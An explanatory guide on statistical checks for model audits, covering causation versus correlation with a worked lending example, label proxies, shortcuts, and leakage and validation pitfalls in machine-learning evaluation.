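# Testing whether a predictive model relies on causation or correlation: statistical checks for model audits

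## What a predictive model learns, and what "relying on causation" can mean

A predictive model is a rule, computed from past cases, that turns information about a new case into an estimate of an outcome. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, and schools to estimate which pupils may drop out. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the organisation, checks whether a model is fit for its purpose. Auditors and regulators often want to know whether a model relies on causation or only on correlation. That question has no single answer because it combines a claim about the model with a claim about the world, and each needs its own evidence.

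### Fitting a model to past cases

Most predictive models are trained by supervised learning on a table of past cases. Each row holds a case's features, which are the model's inputs (such as income or a pattern of pixels), and a label, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. The label may be only a proxy for the outcome people care about. For example, a lender may want to know whether customers will repay in full but have records only of whether their accounts went to a debt collector.

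The developer then chooses a loss function, a formula that scores how far a prediction is from the label. Under squared error, a common choice, a prediction of 0.2 for a borrower who defaults (label 1) has a loss of 0.8², or 0.64. Ideally the developer would pick the rule with the lowest average loss over every case the model could meet. Since nobody has all those cases, a computer searches for the rule with the lowest average loss on the available sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this substitution as the origin of machine learning.

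Nothing in this procedure refers to causes. Suppose that 11% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted. Without any features, the best a model can do is predict 0.11 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.0979. Now add the hour of the application as a feature, and suppose that the 40% of borrowers who applied at night defaulted at a rate of 16.25%, while the rest, who applied by day, defaulted at 7.5%. Predicting those two rates lowers the error to 0.0961. The search would select these predictions because they lower the error, even slightly, whether applying at night led to default or some third thing led to both. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) states that supervised models represent only aspects of the observational distribution, meaning how often features and labels occur together when nobody intervenes, so they generally cannot answer causal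 questions.

### Four causal patterns behind an association

Causal diagrams compactly show what might lie behind an association. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced them in the 1920s. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another marks a possible direct influence. The missing arrows matter more than the ones drawn. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no direct influence, whereas drawing one only allows for an influence, whose strength remains to be estimated.

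In the simplest pattern, the feature is a cause of the outcome (feature → outcome). A larger monthly instalment makes a loan harder to keep up with, so instalment size predicts default, and cutting the instalment should reduce defaults. The effect may be indirect, as when a job loss empties a savings account and the empty account leads to a missed payment.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome (feature ← confounder → outcome). It makes the two correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, irregular income might lead people to fill in loan applications late at night and to miss payments. Applying at night would then predict default without causing it.

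A feature can also be anti-causal, meaning that the outcome causes it (outcome → feature), as when a model predicts a disease from its symptoms. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this arrangement ubiquitous in machine learning and give the example of reading handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page, and the model infers the digit from those marks. Altering the image would not change which digit the writer meant. The causal direction depends on how the data arose, and *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts language tasks on this basis. The text causes the label when annotators read a text and then rate it, but the label causes the text when the label is the prompt a writer was answering.

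Selection can create an association where none existed. If the feature and the outcome (or something closely tied to the outcome) both affect whether a case enters the data, the two become correlated among the included cases (feature → selection ← outcome). This is Berkson's paradox, which Pearl illustrates with two independent coins. Once someone reports that at least one shows tails, a head on the first coin means the second must be tails.

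The same thing could happen to a lender. Suppose it approved past applicants who had a guarantor, a clean repayment record, or both. Half of all applicants had a guarantor and, independently, half had a clean record. With or without a guarantor, 5% of people with a clean record default, as do 20% of people without one. Every approved borrower without a guarantor has a clean record, so 5% of them default. Approved borrowers with a guarantor are evenly split between those with and without a clean record, so 12.5% of them default. A model trained on the approved loans would associate a guarantor with higher risk, although guarantors don't affect defaults in this example.

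### Observing a feature and setting it

Distinguishing these patterns requires an addition to probability notation, which Pearl introduced. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among cases in which X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. On the diagram, setting X means erasing the arrows that point into X, because whatever used to determine X no longer does, and leaving everything else unchanged. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a model might predict birth rates well from the number of storks, but a politician who asks whether more storks would raise the birth rate needs P(Y | do(X = x)), and the model estimates only P(Y | X = x).

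In a hypothetical example of how far the two can diverge, a lender approves all 1,000 applicants. Of the 400 with unstable income, 20% default, and of the 600 with stable income, 5% default. Within each group, the default rate is the same regardless of the hour people apply. People with unstable income mostly apply at night, and people with stable income mostly apply by day.

| | Apply at night | Apply by day | All |
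|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 300 applicants, 60 defaults | 100 applicants, 20 defaults | 400 applicants, 80 defaults (20%) |
| Stable income | 100 applicants, 5 defaults | 500 applicants, 25 defaults | 600 applicants, 30 defaults (5%) |
| All | 400 applicants, 65 defaults (16.25%) | 600 applicants, 45 defaults (7.5%) | 1,000 applicants, 110 defaults (11%) |

Night applicants default more than twice as often as day applicants, entirely because a larger share of them have unstable income. Three quarters of night applicants have unstable income, so their default rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% = 16.25%. Only one in six day applicants has unstable income, so their default rate is 7.5%.

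Now suppose that the lender takes applications only at night, and that all 1,000 people still apply. Nobody's income has changed. The default rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%, and the same sum gives 11% if everyone applies by day. In symbols, with U for the confounder (income) and no other confounder at work:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, u) × P(u | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, u) × P(u)

Both sums run over the values of U and differ only in their weights, because observing that someone applied at night changes the odds that their income is unstable, while making them apply at night does not. The two sums can differ greatly. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor, present with probability p, fully determines both X and Y. Everyone with X = 1 then has Y = 1, yet forcing X to 1 produces Y = 1 only with probability p. If one person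 in a hundred has the factor, X predicts Y perfectly, but forcing X to 1 for everyone leaves the share of people with Y = 1 at 1%.

An auditor with only the bottom row of the lending table could not have worked out the 11%. The same 16.25% and 7.5% would appear if everyone had identical finances and applying late at night itself led people to borrow carelessly. In that case, moving everyone to the day would cut defaults from 11% to 7.5%. Pearl concludes more generally that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. Interpreting an adjustment for income, or for any other variable, therefore requires a judgment about what causes what.

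### Why new data from the same source do not help

The usual check on a model is to measure its performance on held-out cases, which played no part in fitting it. That check catches rules that fit accidents of the training sample, but the night-time association is no accident. Draw another 10,000 applicants from the same population, and about 4,000 will apply at night, of whom about 650 will default, against about 450 of the 6,000 who apply by day. Sampling variation will put the night rate between roughly 15.1% and 17.4% nineteen times out of twenty, and a larger sample would only bring it closer to 16.25%. A model that uses nothing but the hour will have an AUC of about 0.61 in the old sample and the new one alike. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

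Real lending data can look much the same. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that collects payment after shipping. Among customers with a credit-bureau score, 1.97% of those who ordered between midnight and 6am defaulted, compared with 0.94% overall. A model that used ten digital traces, including the time of day, device type and email provider, had an AUC of 0.696, slightly above the bureau score's 0.683. The model's out-of-sample AUC was also 0.683. Adding the bureau score to the model barely changed the weights on the traces.

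Berg and colleagues interpret these traces as proxies for income, character and reputation, and do not try to isolate a single channel. The shop had turned away customers with a predicted default rate above 10%, so selection may also have affected the figures. The out-of-sample result is a good reason to expect the same pattern among the shop's next customers, but not to think that ordering at a different time of day would make a customer less likely to default.

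Whether a feature like this is a problem depends partly on where people will use the model. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unlikely to do so where the model is used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all sorted the original images correctly, so testing on similar images could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

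The same paper describes a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the model made reasonably good predictions, but it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

A feature that does not cause the outcome is not necessarily a shortcut. Symptoms do not cause diseases, yet a doctor can rely on a symptom wherever the disease produces it. The hour of application would become a shortcut if the invented lender expanded into a town whose main employer is a hospital. Many people there have secure salaries and apply after a late shift.

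### Three separate questions

The question of whether a model "relies on causation" combines two separate questions and omits a third that often matters more to the people affected.

Model reliance is a property of the model, defined as how far its output changes when someone changes an input. In the lending case, the model that sees only the hour raises its estimate from 7.5% to 16.25% when the input changes from day to night. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses reliance through accuracy, dividing the model's expected loss after a feature is scrambled across cases by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Scrambling the hour raises the hour-only model's expected loss from 0.0961 to 0.0997, a ratio of about 1.04. A second model that used income stability and ignored the hour would have a ratio of exactly 1 for the hour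 and a lower ordinary expected loss (0.0925). Fisher and colleagues stress that models of nearly equal accuracy can rely on quite different features, so an auditor has to measure reliance in the model actually in use.

Feature effect is how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on the feature. It is a fact about the world, so it doesn't depend on which model the lender buys. The hour of application has a feature effect of zero, because the default rate is 11% whether or not someone changes the hour.

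A model can also ignore a variable that affects the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which X affects M and M affects Y. Once M is known, X adds nothing to the prediction, so a model can predict Y without using X even though changing X would change Y. Similarly, a credit model that sees an applicant's savings balance might give no weight to a job loss that reduced it.

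Published work often confuses a model's reliance on a feature with that feature's causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples from applied papers that interpret attributions, the scores that divide a single prediction among the features, as if they were causal effects. One is the claim that a feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Attribution scores cannot support that claim without strong additional assumptions about how the data arose.

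Effect of use is how much outcomes change because people make decisions with the model instead of without it. Suppose the lender earns €100 on each loan that is repaid and loses €1,000 on each default. Lending to all 1,000 applicants loses €21,000. If the lender uses the hour-only model to refuse everyone who applies at night, it turns away 335 people who would have repaid, but its remaining 555 good loans and 45 defaults earn it €10,500. The model improves the lender's results even though the hour of application has no effect on default. If a default costs only €500, though, lending to everyone earns €34,000 and refusing night applicants earns €33,000, so using the model reduces the lender's earnings by €1,000.

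The answer also depends on what the model replaces. If the lender had previously checked payslips and lent only to the 600 people with stable income, it would have had 30 defaults. Switching to the hour-only model would raise that to 45 on the same number of loans. Applicants may also learn how the model works. If they all apply by day, the model will predict a 7.5% default rate for all of them, but 11% will default.

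On these grounds, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that adopting a prediction system amounts to a change of policy, and that good accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes. They cite a six-year randomised trial in which a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but also an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system had weak or no effects on students. In another example, a pilot randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so the tool could hardly change outcomes, however good its estimates.

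An experiment could in principle answer any of the three questions, but for each one the experimenter would have to vary something different: the input to the software, the feature in people's lives, or the decision-maker's access to the model.

| Question | Answer for the hour-only lending model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliance | High: the estimate moves from 7.5% to 16.25% | Runs of the model on altered inputs |
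| Feature effect | None: 11% default either way | A randomised change to the feature, or existing records plus defensible causal assumptions |
| Effect of use | Depends on the cost of a default and on what the model replaces | A comparison of outcomes with and without the model, ideally with random assignment |

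## Deciding what has to be shown before testing

What people do with the score determines which of these three questions an audit must answer. The auditor first writes down the decision the score informs and the claim that must be true for that decision to make sense. Liu and colleagues advise organisations to do this before looking at any data. A team that starts from the outcomes it already has on file may build an accurate model that does not suit its setting.

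| Use of the score | Claim that must hold | Is correlation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast nobody acts on | Predictions match outcomes in future cases | Yes, while the pattern lasts |
| Ranking people for a fixed action | The same, and the action's value depends on the outcome in a known way | Yes, if the action does not change the outcome |
| Choosing who gets a treatment | The people chosen benefit more than those passed over | No |
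| Telling people what to change | Changing the feature changes the outcome | No |

### When prediction is enough

A lender's finance team may only want to know how many loans will go bad next year. If 10,000 people apply, 4,000 of them at night, the hour-only model predicts 1,100 defaults. The team needs the link between hour and default to last, but it does not need to know why night applicants default more often. The link would not last if everyone switched to applying at the same hour.

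Some decisions also need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker who faces a drought and is considering a rain dance with one who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its owner needs to know only how likely rain is. They write the payoff π as a function of the action X₀ and the outcome Y, and split the value of changing the action into two parts:

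dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first part is the direct value of the action. It depends on Y, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second part contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating that requires causal evidence. The second part is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has no direct value, so the first part is zero and only its effect on the rain matters.

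Approving or refusing a loan on fixed terms is close to the umbrella case. With the earlier gain of €100 and loss of €1,000, lending is profitable on average when 100 × (1 − p) is greater than 1,000 × p, where p is the probability of default, so the lender would approve loans when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. It would approve day applicants, who default at 7.5%, and refuse night applicants, who default at 16.25%, whatever the reason for the difference. If the lender also used the score to set the instalment, its decision would affect defaults and it would need causal evidence.

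Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the pain of surgery for little benefit. They used the records of 98,090 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after the operation. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 43.5% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk. (The article's text gives 56%, but only the 43.5% in its table fits its statement that this group had a tenth of the futile operations.) They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

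Even this use rested on some causal reasoning. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, but signs of need, such as physical therapy and doctor's visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

### Choosing who gets a treatment

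Organisations often use risk scores to decide who gets help meant to change the outcome the model predicts. Ranking by risk then assumes that the people at highest risk benefit most, which may be false. Suppose a lender can offer payment holidays to 100 borrowers. Borrowers who have lost their jobs have a 40% risk of default, and a holiday lowers it to 38%. Borrowers with irregular pay have a 15% risk, and a holiday lowers it to 5%. Giving all 100 holidays to borrowers who have lost their jobs prevents two defaults, while giving them to borrowers with irregular pay prevents ten.

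Ranking by risk uses E[Y(0) | X = x], the average outcome without treatment for people with features x. The decision requires E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the average effect of treatment on them. Liu and colleagues note that risk alone can be enough when a treatment works very well for nearly everyone. They suggest a large cash payment to people about to lose their homes might be such a treatment.

This assumption failed badly in a field experiment. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed randomised reminders to more than 53,000 New York college students to renew their financial-aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. Targeting the students least likely to file did very poorly, while prioritising those with middling chances worked best. They estimated that reminding only the half of students best placed to benefit would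 have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

In the model behind that approach, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If the factor were 1.5, a 5% chance of filing would rise to about 7%, but a 50% chance would rise to 60%. Selecting students with this simple formula worked better than using a more flexible method that estimated effects directly, because the direct estimates were noisy. Effects are harder to estimate than risks, which is one reason organisations use risk instead.

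Evidence from other fields supports this, though it varies in strength. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that required the unemployed people with the longest predicted spells out of work to attend training and job-search services. The predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports a reanalysis of a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points among patients chosen for their estimated benefit, compared with 1.65 points among those chosen for high blood pressure.

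*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,266 patients in Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Some clinics switched from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by predicted benefit when deciding whom care workers should contact first. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, relative to those that did not. But the clinics were not randomised, and most of the authors work for the company that provided the care. All the patients were in the top 30% for risk, so the result supports ranking by benefit within a high-risk group but does not show that risk can be ignored.

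An organisation may still have moral reasons to serve the worst-off first, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In that case it should say so, and the auditor should test whether the score identifies the worst-off.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Past treatment can also distort the records a model learns from. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

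A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that person goes home. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care but 20% would die at home. A model trained on the records would predict 5%. If a hospital relied on that prediction and sent 100 of these patients home, 20 would die instead of 5. Testing on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because they received the same intensive care.

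On one dataset, the project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature a visible weight. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but people could see and correct its weight for asthma, whereas nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer readable model to data from 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspect the same explanation.

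In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually receive. More data will not always make such a model safe for treatment decisions. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that if a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records contain no such patients who went without it. No model could learn from those records what happens when doctors withhold aspirin.

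### Telling people what to change

Advice needs evidence of a feature effect. Telling a rejected applicant to apply during the day next time implies that doing so would make default less likely, but in the lending example it would not.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission, which gave one patient a 93% chance of returning within 30 days. The six features that added most to the score were all drugs the patient had received, including several for chemotherapy. The likely explanation is that the patient had a cancer that was responding badly to treatment, so the score gives no reason to stop the drugs. They state that "the model is not causal" and leave it to human experts to determine the causes.

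A model may also give a cause little or no weight because its effect is hard to estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one feature's coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another's as 4 ± 10. The second estimate is so noisy that shrinking it towards zero may improve predictions, and many machine-learning methods are designed to do this.

### Checking what the label measures

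A model can predict its label well and still be unfit for its purpose because the label is a poor proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that is widely used by US health systems to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its label was the next year's medical costs. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

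The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

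The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this in a simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. They did not train a new model for it, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the figure as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues did train new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with the model trained to predict cost and 26.7% with the one trained to predict chronic conditions. In a separate test on the manufacturer's national data, training on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

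No test of whether the features cause future costs would have found this problem. The researchers found it by taking patients with equal scores and comparing them on a measure other than the label. Ragnedda and Ruiu sensibly propose that every audit name the proxies in use and explain why they represent the underlying goal. Here the audit would have to justify two claims, that cost indicates need and that need indicates benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the second.

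### Saying what "spurious" means

People who commission audits often ask whether a model uses spurious correlations. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises from chance or a confounder rather than causation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, read 65 of them closely, and found four other meanings. Researchers also call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, when it fails on new data, when a human would not use it, or when it causes harm.

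These meanings can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one reliably predicts the other although neither causes the other. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, but a filter that relies on this correlation will also remove innocent posts about them.

The hour of a loan application is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable among the invented lender's current customers. A loan officer might never think to use it. Using it also does harm, because refusing night applicants turns away 95 people with stable incomes who would have repaid. If the auditor only calls the feature "spurious", the lender can't tell which of these faults the auditor found. An auditor who calls a feature "unstable" also has to name the places and times that matter, because every correlation breaks down under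 some conceivable change.

### The written test plan

The auditor should write down these choices before seeing any results, since a team that sets its pass mark afterwards can make almost any model pass. The plan below for the hour-only lending model includes a line for sorting features into causal, arguably causal and anti-causal. It leaves measuring the model's effect on the lender's results to a trial of the deployed system.

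| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Approve or refuse a standard loan on fixed terms in the lender's present town. Nobody uses the score to set terms or advise applicants. |
| Label | Account sent to a debt collector within a year, as a proxy for failure to repay. Compare actual losses on a sample of day and night loans with the same label. |
| Feature classes | Hour of application: not a cause of default, but a stand-in for income stability. |
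| Hypotheses | Day applicants still default at below the break-even rate of 9.1%, and night applicants at above it. This tests for "spurious" in the sense of unstable over time. |
| Pass marks | The 95% confidence interval for the default rate lies wholly below 9.1% for day applicants and wholly above it for night applicants. |
| Data set aside | The last 10,000 applications before launch, when the lender approved everyone. The developers never see them, and the auditor uses them once. |

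If default rates have not changed, the intervals will run from about 6.8% to 8.2% for day applicants and from 15.1% to 17.4% for night applicants, so the model should pass. With only 500 applications, the interval for day applicants would run from about 4.5% to 10.5%, and the model would probably fail even though the pattern still held.

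## Checking for overfitting and leaked information

The lender's test plan sets aside 10,000 applications that the developers never see. Many auditors have no such data and must judge the developers' performance figure from the model and its training table. Overfitting and leakage can both make that figure too high. Overfitting means that the model has fitted chance patterns in the training sample, so it performs worse on new data from the same source. Leakage means that training or model selection used information that would not be available when the model is in use. A clean test set reveals overfitting, but leakage often contaminates the test set too, so the score can stay high until people start using the model.

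### Splitting the data

The simplest procedure uses a single held-out set. The auditor picks, say, 20% of the cases at random and withholds them from the developers. The developers use only the remaining 80% to build the model, including when they fill in missing values and choose features. The auditor then scores the finished model once on the held-out cases. If its AUC is 0.90 on the training cases but 0.61 on the held-out ones, most of its apparent accuracy came from overfitting. However, the held-out score is noisy. With 1,000 held-out cases, of which 110 are defaults, an AUC of about 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03.

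In k-fold cross-validation, the auditor divides the data into k equal parts, or folds (usually five or ten), trains a model on all but one of them, and scores it on the remaining one. The auditor repeats this until every fold has been used once for testing. The average score describes the training procedure rather than any single model, because each round trains a new model.

That procedure often includes choosing settings, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. Developers who pick the setting with the best cross-validated score, and then report that same score, will tend to overstate performance. Nested cross-validation keeps the choice and the evaluation apart:

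1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, run ordinary cross-validation for every candidate setting and pick the best.
3. Refit the model with that setting on all four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that the extra computation may bring little benefit if the team fixed its model in advance and has a large, untouched test set.

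All of this assumes that each row is an independent case, which is often false. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. If recordings from one person fall on both sides of the split, a model can score well by recognising the person, and adding more folds will not fix this. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) cites a study of three-dimensional medical scans in which splitting the data image by image inflated accuracy by up to 30%, compared with keeping all images from each subject or scan on the same side of the split.

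A realistic test also has to allow for the year the lender's label takes to become final. A model launched in January 2026 could have learned only from people who applied before January 2025, so the test should train the model on earlier applications, skip a year and score it on later ones.

| Split | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Random rows | The model works on new cases from the same mix of people, places and dates |
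| Whole people | It works on people it has not met before |
| Whole sites | It works at new sites resembling those in the data (very uncertain with few sites) |
| Earlier and later dates | It works on later cases, at least over the period tested |
| Nested, using any of these splits | The score allows for the search over settings |

How the folds are chosen can change the result. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a software package for finding leaks and tries it on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. A model predicting three-year survival from gene activity had an AUC of 0.717 with random folds and 0.682 when each test fold was a whole study. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that contributed no data.

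### How leaks get in

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using test cases to choose features, and leaving duplicate cases across the two sets. The fifth is using a feature the model should not have. In the other three, the test does not match the claim made for the model, because the test cases are older than the training cases, are related to them, or do not represent the population of interest.

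Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of research affected by these errors. The latest count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in the 2023 article. They call the count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The count doesn't give an error rate, because the list includes only reviews that found errors, and a single review in law supplies 156 of the 648 papers.

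Kapoor and Narayanan also checked how leakage affected one field's conclusions. Of 12 papers that predicted civil wars and shared their code and data, four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. Once the errors were corrected, the advantage vanished in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the other. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, so an auditor needs the code. Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a 21-question form on which developers explain why their model is free of leakage, but an auditor can't verify the answers without the code and data.

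### How much each error matters

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how far leakage distorts a score, using 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no labels. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly on each dataset, then again with one deliberate error, keeping the folds and the random seed the same. Comparing the two runs within each dataset cancels out differences between easy and hard datasets.

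| Error | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the features using all rows | 0.000 |
| Replacing each category with its average label, using all rows | +0.021 |
| Choosing features using all rows | +0.001, or +0.018 with more than one feature per ten rows |
| Stopping training when the test score looks best | +0.008 |
| Reporting the best of ten models on the test data | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 in one experiment, 0 to +0.016 in another |
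| Copying rare cases before splitting | +0.069 with 2,000 rows, +0.247 with 50 |
| Splitting dated records at random | +0.023 across 14 datasets |

Roth found that scaling features (putting them on a common range) before splitting the data hardly matters, although textbooks warn against it. None of nine preprocessing errors of this general kind raised AUC by as much as 0.005, and the largest change was a fall of 0.007 when Roth chained three of them together. Scaling uses only averages and spreads, which barely change when the test rows are included, and it never uses the labels. Replacing categories with their average label, which does use the labels, inflated the score much more.

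Copying rare cases had the worst effect in the table. Developers often do this so that a model gives more weight to a rare outcome such as default. If they copy the cases before splitting the data, the same defaulter can appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can predict that test case correctly just by memorizing it during training.

This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Most of the datasets are clean academic benchmarks, and Roth warns that they do not represent medical records, financial time series or logs from working systems. Roth planted the errors, tested leakage between related cases on only one dataset and has not yet released the raw results. None of the listed experiments separately tests filling in missing values, which three of the four faulty civil-war papers got wrong. Auditors can reasonably check for the larger errors first, but they should still check for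 the others.

### Choosing the winner on the test data

Picking the model with the best test score inflates that score even when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose that ten models each have a true AUC of 0.70, and that their test scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.03. The winner is simply the model with the luckiest error. For m models, the expected size of that error, in standard errors, is

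E[max] = ∫ z × m × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below z. For ten models this comes to 1.54, so the winner's expected score is 0.70 + 1.54 × 0.03, or about 0.746. It looks 0.046 too good. The excess would be 0.017 with two models and 0.075 with a hundred.

In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because developers usually score all the models on the same cases, and an easy batch of cases raises every model's score. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.023, and so would a test set four times the size.

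Roth's figure of 0.040 for ten models is close to the one worked out above, but chance is not the only reason for it. Roth compared the winner with a model picked at random, and some of the models really were better than others. In datasets cut to 100,000 rows, where chance errors are tiny, the winner was still ahead by 0.035. At the median dataset size, Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to chance, using the effect of random seeds as a measure of pure noise. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices.)

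However, the seed results are inconsistent. Choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.045 in one experiment. In another, it added 0.016 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and nothing for logistic regression, whose result doesn't depend on the seed. If the smaller figures are more accurate, chance explains less than half of the gain from picking among models. The seed effect almost disappeared in datasets with 5,000 rows or more.

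An auditor should ask for a log of every model that the developers scored on the test data. If they scored more than one, the selected model needs a new score, either from fresh data or from nested cross-validation of the whole model search.

Teams that expect to consult the same test set many times can set up a reusable holdout in advance, a method Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. The developers never see the test data directly. They send questions to a program that adds controlled random noise to its answers so that no single record affects them much. Roth explains that this permits repeated access with a known guarantee of accuracy. The method cannot correct for earlier access to the test data. Roth prefers a stricter rule of one assessment per test set, because software can enforce it.

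### How wide the margin of error should be

Developers often report a 95% interval around a cross-validated score. The usual method takes the standard deviation of the fold scores, divides it by √k, where k is the number of folds, and multiplies by 1.96. If five folds have AUCs of 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64, the mean is 0.61 and the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.63. This interval is too narrow because dividing by √5 assumes the five scores are independent, when any two of the training sets share three quarters of their cases.

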